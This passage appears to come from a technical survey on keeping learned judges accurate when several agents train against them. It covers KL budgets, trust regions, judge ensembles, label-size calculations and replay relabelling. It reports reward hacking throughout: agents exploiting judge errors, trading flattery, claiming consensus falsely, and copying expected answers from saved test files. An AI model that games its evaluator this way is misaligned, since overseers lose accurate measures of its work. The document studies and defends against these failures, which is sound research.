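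Agents can vary their play more within the same budget if the judge's first data is varied. If that data is an equal mixture of play from five pairings of agents, play identical to any one pairing's has a KL divergence from the mixture of at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Developers still have to set the budget by testing the judge at several distances, since a shift of 40 nats could be harmless rephrasing or a new kind of deception.

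### One learner at a time

While its co-players are frozen, an agent faces a fixed environment, as most single-agent algorithms assume. The judge's task is also narrower. When the buyer is training, every episode pairs some version of it with the same seller, so the judge's data need to cover only changes in the buyer's behavior.

But a frozen co-player can't adapt while the other player trains. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player picks rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. Its opponent's best response is to play paper every time, which earns only 0.1 points a round on average. If the opponent trains long enough to learn this, the first player can then learn to play scissors every time and win every round. The players have gone from a slight imbalance to always playing one move, and they may keep circling without approaching the equilibrium.

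With a learned judge, freezing the buyer also stops it from learning to expose the seller's misleading claims, as it might otherwise do. The Self-RedTeam attacker, for example, relied mostly on a single tactic when its defender was frozen. Taking turns doesn't keep the judge accurate either. R-Zero trained its question-writer and solver in turn, and its labels still got worse. Developers who alternate should end each turn after the learner has changed a little, instead of waiting for it to stop improving.

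### Trust regions for several agents

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one that estimates from current episodes still roughly hold. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show that giving each agent its own trust region isn't enough. Two agents each choose a number, and both receive the product as their reward. The numbers are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around means of −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06.

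A limit of 0.5 nats lets each agent move its mean by 1. The first agent raises its mean to 0.75 because its partner's mean is positive. The second agent lowers its mean to −0.75 because the first agent's mean was negative before the update. Either move alone would have raised the reward, but together they reduce it to −0.56. If the second agent instead updates after the first has moved, it moves the same distance but raises its mean to 1.25, and the reward becomes 0.94.

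Kuba and colleagues therefore update agents in sequence, with each one taking account of the changes before it. For cooperative games, they prove that

J(new) ≥ J(old) + Σᵢ [ Lᵢ − C × KLᵢ ]

J is the team's expected return, Lᵢ is agent i's estimated gain given the earlier agents' updates, and KLᵢ is the largest change in its policy in any state. Each agent can keep its term, Lᵢ − C·KLᵢ, at zero by not moving, so the return can't fall if every agent accepts only updates that make its term positive. The constant C is 4γA/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on future rewards and A is the largest possible difference between an action's value and the average. If γ is 0.99 and A is 1, C is 39,600, so the estimated gain must be more than about 40 points to offset a policy change of 0.001 nats. Practical trust-region algorithms replace this penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL, which allows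 useful steps but gives up the strict guarantee.

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much each agent's environment changes from one update to the next. If the other agents' joint policy moves by at most δ nats, the agent's transition probabilities and rewards change by an amount at most proportional to √δ. Halving this bound therefore requires cutting δ to a quarter, which slows the agents' learning.

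One method divides a joint limit δ among the agents. Equal shares work badly if two agents depend closely on each other and a third works independently, because the limit is then too loose for the pair and too tight for the third. The method therefore estimates these dependencies during training and adjusts the shares. In tests on four cooperative tasks, it clearly beat equal shares on the two more complex ones and did about the same on the simpler two.

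Those shares would be unsuitable as a judge's budget. The independent agent can change a lot without affecting the other two, but a judge that reads the whole episode still has to score that agent's new behaviour.

PPO limits how far an agent moves by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set factor, such as 1.2. If five agents each raise the probability of their action by that factor, the probability of their joint action rises by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Holding the joint change to 1.2 would require a factor of about 1.04 for each agent. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2022) proves an improvement guarantee that depends on the sum of all the agents' changes. In the paper's experiments with teams in the game StarCraft, the best clipping range depended strongly on the number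 of agents.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the maximum joint KL over all states is at most the sum of the agents' individual maxima. Limiting each agent's KL separately therefore also limits the joint KL, but the separate limits may be stricter than necessary because the agents can reach their maxima in different states.

All of these results limit the distance between consecutive policies. A judge's accuracy depends on the distance from its training data, and that distance can keep growing even if every step stays within the limits. For a normal distribution with a fixed spread, KL grows with the square of the distance the mean moves, so 100 steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction add up to 100 nats. In random directions, they would average 1 nat. An agent that keeps exploiting the same error in the judge is closer to the first case. The return J would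 also be the judge's score, so even a perfect guarantee of improvement would apply only to the proxy reward.

### A penalty for leaving the data

A penalty can tie the agents to the data itself. In the experiments described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues trained a model, π_b, to imitate the play in the judge's data, and added a term to the reward at each step:

r(s, a) + β log π_b(s, a)

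Here r is the judge's reward, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 for each agent, and a is the joint action in state s. The logarithm is close to zero for common actions and strongly negative for rare ones. The researchers varied β on their most diverse data set, with ten runs per setting.

| β | Tag | Overcooked | Reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 0 | −19.7 | −22.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 0 | −19.4 | −22.0 |
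| 1 | 11.0 | 150 | −18.9 | −20.8 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 239 | −18.3 | −20.5 |
| 100 | 29.5 | 240 | −18.5 | −20.4 |

Without the penalty, the agents scored nothing in Overcooked and did badly in Tag. The middle setting was unreliable in Overcooked, with a standard deviation of 87 across runs.

The researchers clipped the whole term at −10, so raising β changes which joint actions get the full penalty but can't push the penalty above 10. Without the clip, a β of 100 would give a joint action with a probability of 1% a penalty of 461, far more than the judge's reward could offset. With the clip, all joint actions with a probability below about 90% get the same penalty and differ only in the judge's reward. When β is 10, the same is true of joint actions with a probability below 37%.

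A penalty of 10 is still large compared with the judge's reward, but it probably did little harm because a quarter of the data was expert play. An agent held close to poor data would learn to play poorly. The ablation has no run with the penalty alone, so it doesn't show how much of the final score came from the judge and how much from imitation. The agents also learned only from stored episodes. In that setting, a learning algorithm can overestimate the value of actions missing from the data even when every reward is correct, so part of the penalty's benefit may be unrelated to the judge.

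Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, the term above also discourages randomness, which some equilibria require. Suppose the data contain one opening 60% of the time and another 40%. A KL penalty is smallest when the agent keeps the same mix, but this term is smallest when the agent always uses the first opening. At β = 1, the average penalty is then 0.51, compared with 0.67 for the mix.

When two agents compete and each one's reward is its own score minus the other's, a joint penalty applied to both scores cancels out, so developers should subtract the penalty after taking the difference.

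### Order of play and rewards for stability

Another approach is to make co-players easier to predict. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train a Leader to answer a prompt and a Follower to read that answer and write a better one. A fixed pairwise judge compares the two answers. For a Leader's answer y, the Follower's best policy is

ω*(y′ | y) ∝ ω_ref(y′ | y) × exp( P(y′ preferred to y) / τ )

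where ω_ref is the Follower's starting policy and τ is the strength of its KL penalty. The Leader's policy doesn't appear in the formula. When the Leader changes, the Follower meets different answers, but the best reply to any particular answer stays the same. The Follower also learns faster, by a factor κ, so the Leader trains against a Follower that has nearly settled.

This didn't stop the agents from exploiting the judge. The judge combined five reward models, two of which rewarded less wordy and less complex answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and κ = 1, the judge preferred the Leader's answers to the original model's 85% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for higher values of κ. But the trained model answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more detail. A developer who chose κ by the judge's score would have picked this run. The two roles learned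 at the same rate with κ = 1, so a faster Follower might have helped, but a single failed setting is weak evidence for that.

An agent can also learn to keep its co-player steady. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, use the reward

(1 − w) × task reward + w × stability reward

The stability reward is the negative of the distance between the co-player's estimated strategies in two consecutive interactions. In a driving simulation, if the agent overtook a slower car early on the left, that car moved right in the next interaction. Otherwise, the car tried to cut the agent off in whichever lane the agent had last used. Only the agent with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. When w, the weight on the stability reward, was 1, agents kept their partners' strategies stable but ignored the task.

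The co-players in these simulations followed fixed rules for changing strategy, and the task reward was known. Wang and colleagues note that some co-players can't be steadied. Steadying the others doesn't hurt the agent in the long run if one of the steady strategies is at least as good for the agent as any other. With a learned judge, the agents might also settle on something the judge overrates. For example, a buyer and seller who always flatter each other would earn the highest possible stability reward, even if the judge overrates flattery.

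### When a limit only postpones the failure

Limits also hold back good new behaviour, because a useful tactic uses as much of a KL budget as a harmful one. Suppose buyers asked for an inspection report in one of every 10,000 conversations in the judge's data. Raising that to half of conversations would use about 3.9 nats, and so would the same increase in an equally rare misleading tactic by a seller.

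Increasing the tactic's frequency uses much less of the budget while the tactic is still uncommon. Raising it to 1% of conversations uses only 0.04 nats, and 10,000 new conversations would then include about 100 examples for people to label. If developers add those conversations to the judge's data at the same 1% frequency and measure the budget from there, reaching half of conversations uses 1.6 nats instead of 3.9. Agents can therefore still discover new tactics under a limit, provided that someone labels what they discover.

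Without new labels, a limit on speed only postpones the failure. In the 40-nat budget example, slowing the seller doubles the number of updates, but the agents still end up 40 nats from the data. Renewing the budget without improving the judge lets them drift further. Taking turns and using small trust regions also only delay the failure. A fixed cap prevents further drift, but only by ending training or holding the agents near their current play. Developers should therefore restart the budget only after refitting the judge on fresh labels or returning the policies to their starting point.

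Some failures can occur after very little movement. In the stag hunt, a partner's shift of 0.10 nats was enough to make the judge rank the wrong action first, and a 40-nat budget would have allowed that shift. The judge may also have been wrong from the start about play that was common in its data. Developers can find such errors only by checking the judge's scores against labels from a more reliable source.

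## Testing whether the judge is still right

People can check directly whether a judge is still accurate by labelling the agents' current play, but this takes their time. Between rounds of labelling, developers can run checks that need only computing time. The table lists the checks roughly in order of the resources they need.

| Check | Main cost | Alarm | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among judges | Running several judges | Scores spread further apart | Errors that all the judges share |
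| Drift in episode statistics | Logging and counting | Play no longer resembles the judge's data | Familiar play whose correct score has changed |
| Agreement with fresh labels | Raters' time | The judge matches people less often | Errors that raters also make |
| True outcomes | Building a task with a known result | Scores rise while results don't | Qualities that the result doesn't measure |

### Disagreement among several judges

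A developer can train several judges on the same comparisons, starting from different models, and put their scores on a common scale. If the judges have learned different rules that fit those comparisons equally well, their scores will tend to diverge on unfamiliar play.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this divergence measures. In their simplest model, each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, a part c that all the judges share and an individual part u. If disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their average, then

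error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Suppose four judges each have an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the disagreement is 0.75 and the average score has an error variance of 0.25. If 90% of the variance is shared, the disagreement falls to 0.075, but the error variance of the average rises to 0.925. A developer who watched only the disagreement would think the judges had improved.

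A better statistic computed from the same scores wouldn't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates misleading conversations by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the judges were accurate and those conversations were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or extra assumptions about the errors.

Reward models also share errors in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined five behaviors that language models used to exploit groups of reward models, and every reward model in the group rewarded these behaviors. In one case, the trained model's answers doubled in length.

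Disagreement between judges still helps catch errors that individual judges make. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained single agents on either the lowest score from a group of reward models or their average score with a penalty for disagreement. Both methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. But once disagreement affects the reward, it is no longer an independent check, because training favours episodes that fool all the judges in the same way. Zhou's panel of three judges passed more wrong answers after its verdict became the training reward.

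### Drift in episode statistics

Developers can log simple statistics about each episode, such as the length of messages, the number of offers and whether the agents reached a deal. If a statistic moves outside its usual range in the judge's training data, the judge may no longer be reliable.

Some exploits leave recognisable phrases, which a program can count with very little compute. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from work on AMPO, a method for training agents to handle social situations. Some outputs repeated "goal achieved", claimed a consensus before any discussion, or ended by summarising an agreement that nobody had made.

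With several agents, the statistics also have to cover combinations of behaviour. Suppose sellers mislead in 20% of conversations and buyers are trusting in 50%. If misleading sellers at first meet only suspicious buyers and later meet only trusting ones, the most harmful combination goes from 0% to 20% of conversations, even if each agent's own statistics stay the same.

The judge's output needs monitoring too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing readable ratings, and the surrounding software silently recorded 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was closer to the typical human rating than the original judge's 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the broken judge.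 A count of unreadable replies would have exposed the fault.

Like KL divergence, these statistics measure accuracy poorly, because harmless rephrasing can trigger an alarm while a change in a partner's behavior in the stag hunt may not. They are most useful for deciding when to pay for labels.

### How many labels a test needs

Suppose a judge agreed with people on 75% of comparisons when its developers fitted it, and they want to know whether agreement has fallen to 65%. The *One-Sample Proportion Calculator* gives the standard formula for the number of labels, here in its one-sided form:

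n = [ z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The old agreement rate p₀ is 0.75, and the lower rate p₁ is 0.65. In a one-sided 5% test, the developers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when agreement hasn't fallen, which makes z_α 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 65%, z_β is 0.842. The result is

n = (0.712 + 0.401)² / 0.01 ≈ 124

The developers would flag a problem if the judge matched people on 85 or fewer of the 124 comparisons. Detecting a smaller fall in agreement takes many more labels, about 482 for a fall to 70% compared with about 32 for a fall to 55%. The statistics program Stata can do these calculations with its `power oneproportion` command, which has an option for one-sided tests.

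The formula treats the original 75% as exact. If that figure also comes from a sample, the developers need about 259 labels each from early and current play. Each label should come from a separate episode, because ten comparisons from one conversation contain less information than ten from different conversations.

Repeated testing produces false alarms. If nothing changes over 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Developers should therefore confirm an alarm on a second sample before they refit the judge.

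The judge's agreement rate with human raters also depends on how consistent the raters are. In the human evaluation of AMPO, pairs of raters agreed on which dialogue was better 73.39% of the time. If raters choose between two options and make independent mistakes, that rate implies that each is right about 84% of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match a single rater on only about 84% of comparisons. If new tactics make conversations harder to rate, agreement can fall even if the judge is as accurate as before, so two people should label some of the same episodes.

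Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the quality measure look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. If the shared error has a variance of 1 and a rater's noise has a variance of 0.5, a developer who treats the rater as correct will estimate the shared variance as 1.5. With two raters, the developer can calculate each judge's errors against each rater and take the covariance between the two sets. The raters' noise then cancels, provided the raters' errors are independent of each other.

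### Labels from the current pairings

The 124 labels have to come from the current agents playing each other. Suppose agreement on current play has fallen to 65%, but half the sample comes from older pairings, where agreement is still 75%. The expected agreement is then 70%, and the chance of an alarm drops from 80% to about 37%. Pairing the current buyer with an old seller would be no better, because it would leave out whatever the seller has learned since.

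Even on a random sample of current play, average agreement can hide a serious failure. If a misleading tactic appears in 10% of conversations and agreement on those falls from 75% to 25%, overall agreement falls by only 5 points. But if the judge overrates the tactic, training will make it more common. Developers should therefore also label some of the highest-scoring episodes, and report those results separately because the episodes aren't representative.

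Raters can also share the judge's errors, as in El and Zou's sales experiment. Raters asked to penalise false claims need the product description as well as the conversation.

### Small samples and tuned judges

A judge's agreement with the labels on examples used to tune it is a poor estimate of its agreement on other examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the prompted judge matched the labels for 12 of the 15 code directories that developers used to tune it (80%), but only 28 of the 54 in the full suite (51.9%). If the full suite includes those 15, as the description of the labels implies, the judge matched 16 of the other 39 (41%).

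Luck may explain some of the gap. A judge whose true agreement is 52% will match at least 12 of 15 labels about 2.5% of the time, and trying several prompts and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely. The labels also came from different sources, since senior engineers rated the 15 directories and a language model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39. The fall to 51.9% therefore doesn't reliably measure how much the judge's agreement with people declined.

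A frozen test set, which nobody uses to adjust the judge, avoids the tuning problem, but it also has to be large enough. Several test sets in the same paper had only four to eight cases, so a single case changed the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

### True outcomes

A program can check the results of some tasks without a judge. Zhou's hidden anchor did this for maths answers. For negotiation, developers can give each agent a private value for the goods and calculate its profit from the final deal.

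Wang and colleagues tested their AMPO agents this way in NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games they hadn't used in training. In a buying-and-selling game with GPT-4o, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model earned an average profit of 11.90 before training and 17.94 after. The two sides' combined profit rose from 13.87 to 23.96, so the model didn't gain simply by taking money from its partner. These results are better evidence of bargaining skill than a higher score from a judge, but profit wouldn't show whether the agent had misled its partner.

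Agents can also undermine a check against known outcomes by finding the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that found saved results from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract-review test, but the same system passed only 68.1% without access to the files. One faulty case exposed the cheating, because no honest reading of the contract could have produced its expected answer. The paper recommends planting such cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

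### Comparing judge versions with agent generations

After refitting a judge several times, developers can test every version on play from every generation of agents. The table uses invented figures to show the percentage of comparisons on which each version agrees with people.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 76 | 68 | 59 |
| Judge 2 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
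| Judge 3 | 72 | 74 | 76 |

Each judge's training data include play up to the generation with the same number, so reading along a row shows the judge going stale. Judge 1 scores 76% on the play it was fitted to, 68% one generation later and 59% after two. Judge 2 also loses 8 points after one generation, so these developers should probably refit the judge at least once per generation.

Forgetting shows up as falling agreement down a column. On generation 1, agreement falls from 76% with judge 1 to 72% with judge 3, which suggests that refitting has made the judge somewhat less accurate on old play. This loss matters if the agents return to old tactics or train against stored opponents.

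The diagonal is steady at 76%, 75% and 76%, so refitting restores accuracy on current play. A fall to 76%, 70% and 64% could have meant that the episodes had become harder to judge or the raters less consistent. Judge 3 scores 76% on generation 3, so judge 1's poor score there can't be simply because those episodes are impossible to judge.

The table needs only three sets of labels, one per generation, because every judge can score the same episodes. With 124 labels in each set, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the apparent forgetting, a 4-point difference or about five episodes, could easily be chance. If judge 1 alone was right on ten episodes and judge 3 alone on five, two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least that favourable to judge 1 about 15% of the time. The 17-point gap between the same judges on generation 3 is much harder to attribute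 to chance.

The judges cannot be trained on any of these labels, because the diagonal would then partly measure how well each judge had memorised its examples.

### Partners from other training runs

The table above covers only agents that trained together. They may have learned habits that work only with each other, and a judge tested on their play together may be inaccurate when they play with anyone else. Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced joint-policy correlation to measure how far agents overfit to their training partners.

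To measure it, researchers repeat the same training run several times with different random seeds. They then pair every first player with every second player and put the average returns in a matrix. The diagonal contains pairs that trained together, and the other cells contain pairs from different runs. If D is the average on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

loss = (D − O) / D

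Lanctot and colleagues tested this in laser tag, where two agents score points by hitting each other with beams. On the smallest map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map the loss was 71.7%, although the training runs differed only in their random seeds. The loss was close to zero in two other games, one about gathering apples and one about reaching a destination, probably because those games required little coordination.

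These returns came from the games' rules. If the scores come from a learned judge instead, developers shouldn't put Bradley–Terry scores into the formula, because those scores have no meaningful zero and adding a constant to all of them changes the result. For example, adding 10 to both laser-tag averages would reduce the loss from 34.2% to 25.7%. Human ratings or true payoffs with a meaningful zero would work better.

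A second matrix, showing how often the judge agrees with people in each cell, would test the judge itself. If agreement is 75% on the diagonal and 60% elsewhere, the judge is less accurate for partners that did not train together. This can happen even when the loss in returns is small, because agents can get the same return through behavior that the judge scores differently.

### Acceptance tests for finished agents

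Before release, developers need to know whether the agents are good, as well as whether the judge is accurate. One test is to pair the agents with partners they never met in training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) does this in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two language models exchange messages and divide coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and neither player knows at first which value is theirs. Their combined score is highest when they share their information honestly and the coins go to the player who values them more.

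The researchers trained some agents on the two players' combined reward and others with AdAlign, a method that encourages agents to return cooperation and punish greed. They then paired each kind with agents that had learned to be greedy through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows average rewards per round.

| Training | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
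|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| AdAlign | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A developer who tested the agents only in self-play would choose those trained on the combined reward, even though greedy partners can easily exploit them. The rewards come from the game's rules, so this weakness isn't caused by a faulty judge.

AMPO's gains carried over to a new partner. On hard social scenarios, the trained Qwen model's goal rating was higher than the original model's by 1.64 points when each played a copy of itself and by 1.60 points when each played GPT-4o.

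A second judge can show whether an improvement depends on the judge used in training. Wang and colleagues trained with scores from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and used GPT-4o for the main evaluation. They added Claude and Llama as judges when comparing AMPO with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On the hard scenarios, AMPO led by 0.41 points according to GPT-4o, 0.31 according to Claude and 0.14 according to Llama. A lead under all three judges is only moderate evidence that AMPO is better, since judges from different developers can share errors.

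Measuring other qualities can reveal declines that the training reward doesn't capture. Wang and colleagues first trained their models to imitate examples, then used reinforcement learning with GRPO. GRPO raised the Qwen model's goal rating on hard scenarios from 7.14 to 7.44, but its average over seven social qualities fell from 3.47 to 3.41. A Llama model showed the same pattern. The declines are small, but a developer who looked only at the goal rating would have missed them.

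Human raters are a stronger check. For AMPO, three people compared pairs of dialogues in random order without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred AMPO to the alternatives on goals, relationships and material benefits, and a check for the known reward-hacking phrases found none. Using human raters is worthwhile because, in earlier work on the same kind of task, GPT-4 rated a trained agent 1.42 points higher than people did.

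The most demanding test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it, which approximates a best response. Piche and colleagues did this with a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The learner did badly at first but began exploiting the larger model after about 50 training steps. Rock-paper-scissors hands decided which player valued the coins more, and one of the learner's tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. Against frozen AdAlign agents, new learners couldn't gain an advantage and learned to cooperate instead.

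Trained opponents give only a lower bound on what an agent could gain by changing its policy. If they find no exploit, a longer run or a better learner still might.

With a learned judge, developers can test the finished agent by training the newcomer on true outcomes. They can also test the judge by training the newcomer on the judge's scores, provided people then label the newcomer's play. Both tests change only one agent at a time, so they can miss an error that two agents exploit together. In the earlier example of mutual flattery, a newcomer trained on the judge's scores with a flattering partner would also learn to flatter, and its high score would look like successful cooperation until someone read the conversations.

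## Relabelling stored experience

When developers replace a judge, they may still have thousands of stored episodes scored by the old one. Researchers use "relabelling" for two different responses. In reward recomputation, the training program rescores the stored episodes with the newest judge. In fresh labelling, people or a trusted grader judge episodes from the current agents.

Recomputation takes only computing time, but it adds no information about what people prefer. Suppose the old judge gave misleading conversations 5 points. If the new judge gives them 2, recomputation applies that correction to every stored copy. If the new judge still gives them 5, recomputation writes 5 again, and only fresh labels can correct the mistake.

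### Scores from several judges in one buffer

Off-policy algorithms learn from stored experience, including experience from earlier policies. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used one of them, soft actor-critic (SAC), to train simulated robots from preferences. Leaving out a term that encourages varied behaviour, the target for SAC's critic at each stored step is

target = r + γ × (predicted value of the next state)

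where r is the stored reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. The critic minimises its squared error, so if the same action has several different rewards in the buffer, it learns roughly their average.

Suppose both judges give honest conversations 4 points, and 80% of the stored misleading ones still have the old score of 5, while the rest have the new score of 2. The average for misleading conversations is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4, so the critic ranks them above honest ones, although the current judge ranks them well below. The critic's target also includes the value of the next state, so the error spreads to actions that lead up to misleading ones. Even if the new judge only scores everything 3 points higher, which leaves the rankings unchanged, the critic will favour whatever is most common in recent data.

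Lee and colleagues avoid the mixture with this procedure:

1. The robot first explores for 10,000 steps without feedback. Its reward is higher when its state is far from the states already in the buffer.
2. Every 20,000 steps, a teacher compares a batch of pairs of short clips.
3. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. The program recomputes the reward for every step in the buffer, including those from the exploration phase.
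5. The robot keeps acting and SAC trains on random samples from the whole buffer, until the next batch of comparisons.

To measure what each part contributes, Lee and colleagues used 1,400 comparisons, in 20 batches of 70, to train a four-legged robot to walk. A program made the comparisons from the true reward. Over ten runs, recomputation significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. The researchers show these improvements as learning curves and don't state the final returns. The complete system performed as well as SAC did when trained directly on the true reward.

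Later evidence is consistent with this but less direct. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of benchmark tests, compared PEBBLE with a PPO-based method. Both methods had the exploration phase and chose comparisons in the same way. PEBBLE did better in most tests, but the two methods used different learning algorithms, so recomputation may explain only part of the gap. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) also used recomputation to train a traffic-light controller on preferences from GPT-4.1 nano. All of these experiments trained a single agent.

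Rescoring takes little compute when the judge is a small network. With a language model as judge, rescoring 5,000 conversations after each of 20 updates would take 100,000 calls. The program can avoid some of these calls by scoring a conversation only when it is needed, as Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari games.

On-policy algorithms such as PPO don't need relabelling. They collect a batch of episodes, update the policy and discard the batch, so every reward comes from the current reward model as long as developers change reward models between batches. But PPO also keeps a value network, which has learned to predict the old reward model's scores, so Ackermann and colleagues reset that network each time they retrained their reward model. They got better results by training for longer between changes, and suspect this was because a newly reset value network is inaccurate at first.

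### A teacher for each agent

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, apply recomputation to cooperative teams. In their system, MAGPIE, each agent has its own teacher, who compares clips by how well that agent contributes to the team's goal. Each agent also has its own reward model, which takes the state and all the agents' actions as input.

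Every 500 iterations, each agent's teacher compares 300 pairs of clips, and the program refits that agent's reward model. The program then adds the models' outputs to get a single team reward, rescores the whole buffer with it, and continues training with QMIX, a standard off-policy algorithm for teams.

The researchers tested MAGPIE on four tasks. Two were Spread and Reference, which Zhang and colleagues had used in their coverage experiments. In the third, a stationary agent sees which landmark is the target and has to tell a moving agent where to go. The fourth is a simulated phone factory with three agents, one each for mounting components, assembly and testing. Each agent sets its stage to one of three speeds. The team earns 0.5 points for each finished phone and loses points when a queue overflows or a machine uses energy. In all four tasks, the teachers were programs with hand-written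 rules.

Over five runs per task, MAGPIE's returns were comparable to those of QMIX trained on the true reward, though slightly lower in Spread. Its returns also stayed close to QMIX's in Spread with three to six agents. Learning and applying the reward models added at most about 1% to the training time.

These results don't show how much recomputation contributed. In one test, Mu and colleagues removed recomputation and the regular collection of new comparisons together, and the agents no longer learned Spread successfully. Either change could have caused the failure.

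Adding the reward models' outputs is also risky, because the scale of a Bradley–Terry model depends on how consistent its teacher is. Suppose one agent's teacher picks the better of two clips 95% of the time, and another agent's teacher picks it 73% of the time when the difference in quality is equally large. The fitted score gaps would be about 3 and 1, so the first agent's performance would count three times as much in the team reward. Developers should put the models on a common scale before adding their outputs.

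Errors in the reward models also add up across agents and steps. Mu and colleagues prove a version of the earlier 2e limit on what an agent can gain by switching alone. If each of n agents has a reward model that is wrong by at most ε per step, the limit is 2nε/(1 − γ), which is 6 points for three agents with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The method also assumes that when one agent improves, the others don't lose more than it gains, which rules out most bargaining between a buyer and a seller.

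### Old co-players in the buffer

Recomputation corrects the stored rewards but doesn't change the co-players' stored actions. Suppose the early seller accepted a low offer 60% of the time, and the current seller accepts it 15% of the time. The buyer gets 10 points if the seller accepts and 0 otherwise.

| Seller's reply | Frequency in the buffer | Current frequency | Weight | Buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
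| Accepts | 60% | 15% | 0.25 | 10 |
| Refuses | 40% | 85% | 2.125 | 0 |

Every reward in the buffer is correct, but the rewards for low offers average 6 points, and a low offer is now worth only 1.5. So the buyer will make too many low offers, even with a perfect judge.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this with importance weights. The program stores the probability of each co-player's action along with the action. When it later learns from that step, it multiplies the step's loss by

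weight = (current probability of the co-player's action) / (its probability at the time)

In the example, an acceptance gets a weight of 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 and a refusal gets 0.85/0.4 = 2.125. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.25 × 10 = 1.5, the correct value. With several co-players, the program multiplies their ratios together. The correction is exact only if the agents observe the full state.

Foerster and colleagues use an algorithm that learns from single steps, so each weight is a product over co-players but not over turns. A judge that scores a whole conversation needs a weight for the whole conversation, and such weights quickly become extreme. For a conversation with ten low offers, the weight is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, if the seller accepts them all, and about 1,900 if the seller refuses them all. Assuming the replies are independent, 1,000 stored conversations would be worth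 only about two current ones, because a few large weights dominate the average.

The usual remedy is to truncate the weights. Foerster and colleagues kept theirs between 0.01 and 2, which makes learning steadier but leaves some of the original bias. In the ten-offer conversations, those limits would give an average of 3.3 acceptances, whereas the true figure is 1.5 with the current seller and 6 with the early one. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two simpler options, keeping only recent experience and switching off the buffer.

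### Recording when the data were gathered

Foerster and colleagues also tried adding a "fingerprint" to the learner's input, made up of the training iteration and the current rate of random exploration. The learner can then predict different values for the same action at different stages of training. For example, a buyer could learn that low offers worked early on and stopped working later. When the learner acts, it receives the current fingerprint, which few stored episodes share, so it has to extrapolate from slightly older ones.

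The researchers compared both corrections in three-against-three and five-against-five StarCraft battles. Each agent controlled one soldier, and the game's built-in program controlled the enemy. The reward came from damage and surviving health, not a learned reward model, so these experiments tested only how the corrections handled experience with older versions of the co-players.

When the networks saw only the current observation, fingerprints improved performance dramatically and importance weights improved it slightly. Using both was no better than using fingerprints alone. The weights helped little because exploration fell from 100% to 2% during training, which made the policies nearly deterministic. Most stored actions then had a weight close to zero, so few experiences affected learning.

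Neither correction helped in the smaller battles when the networks saw the battle's history. Those networks could already infer from random-looking moves that an episode came from early in training. Language-model agents also read the whole conversation, so they may benefit less from a fingerprint, unless the old and new co-players behave alike until a late turn.

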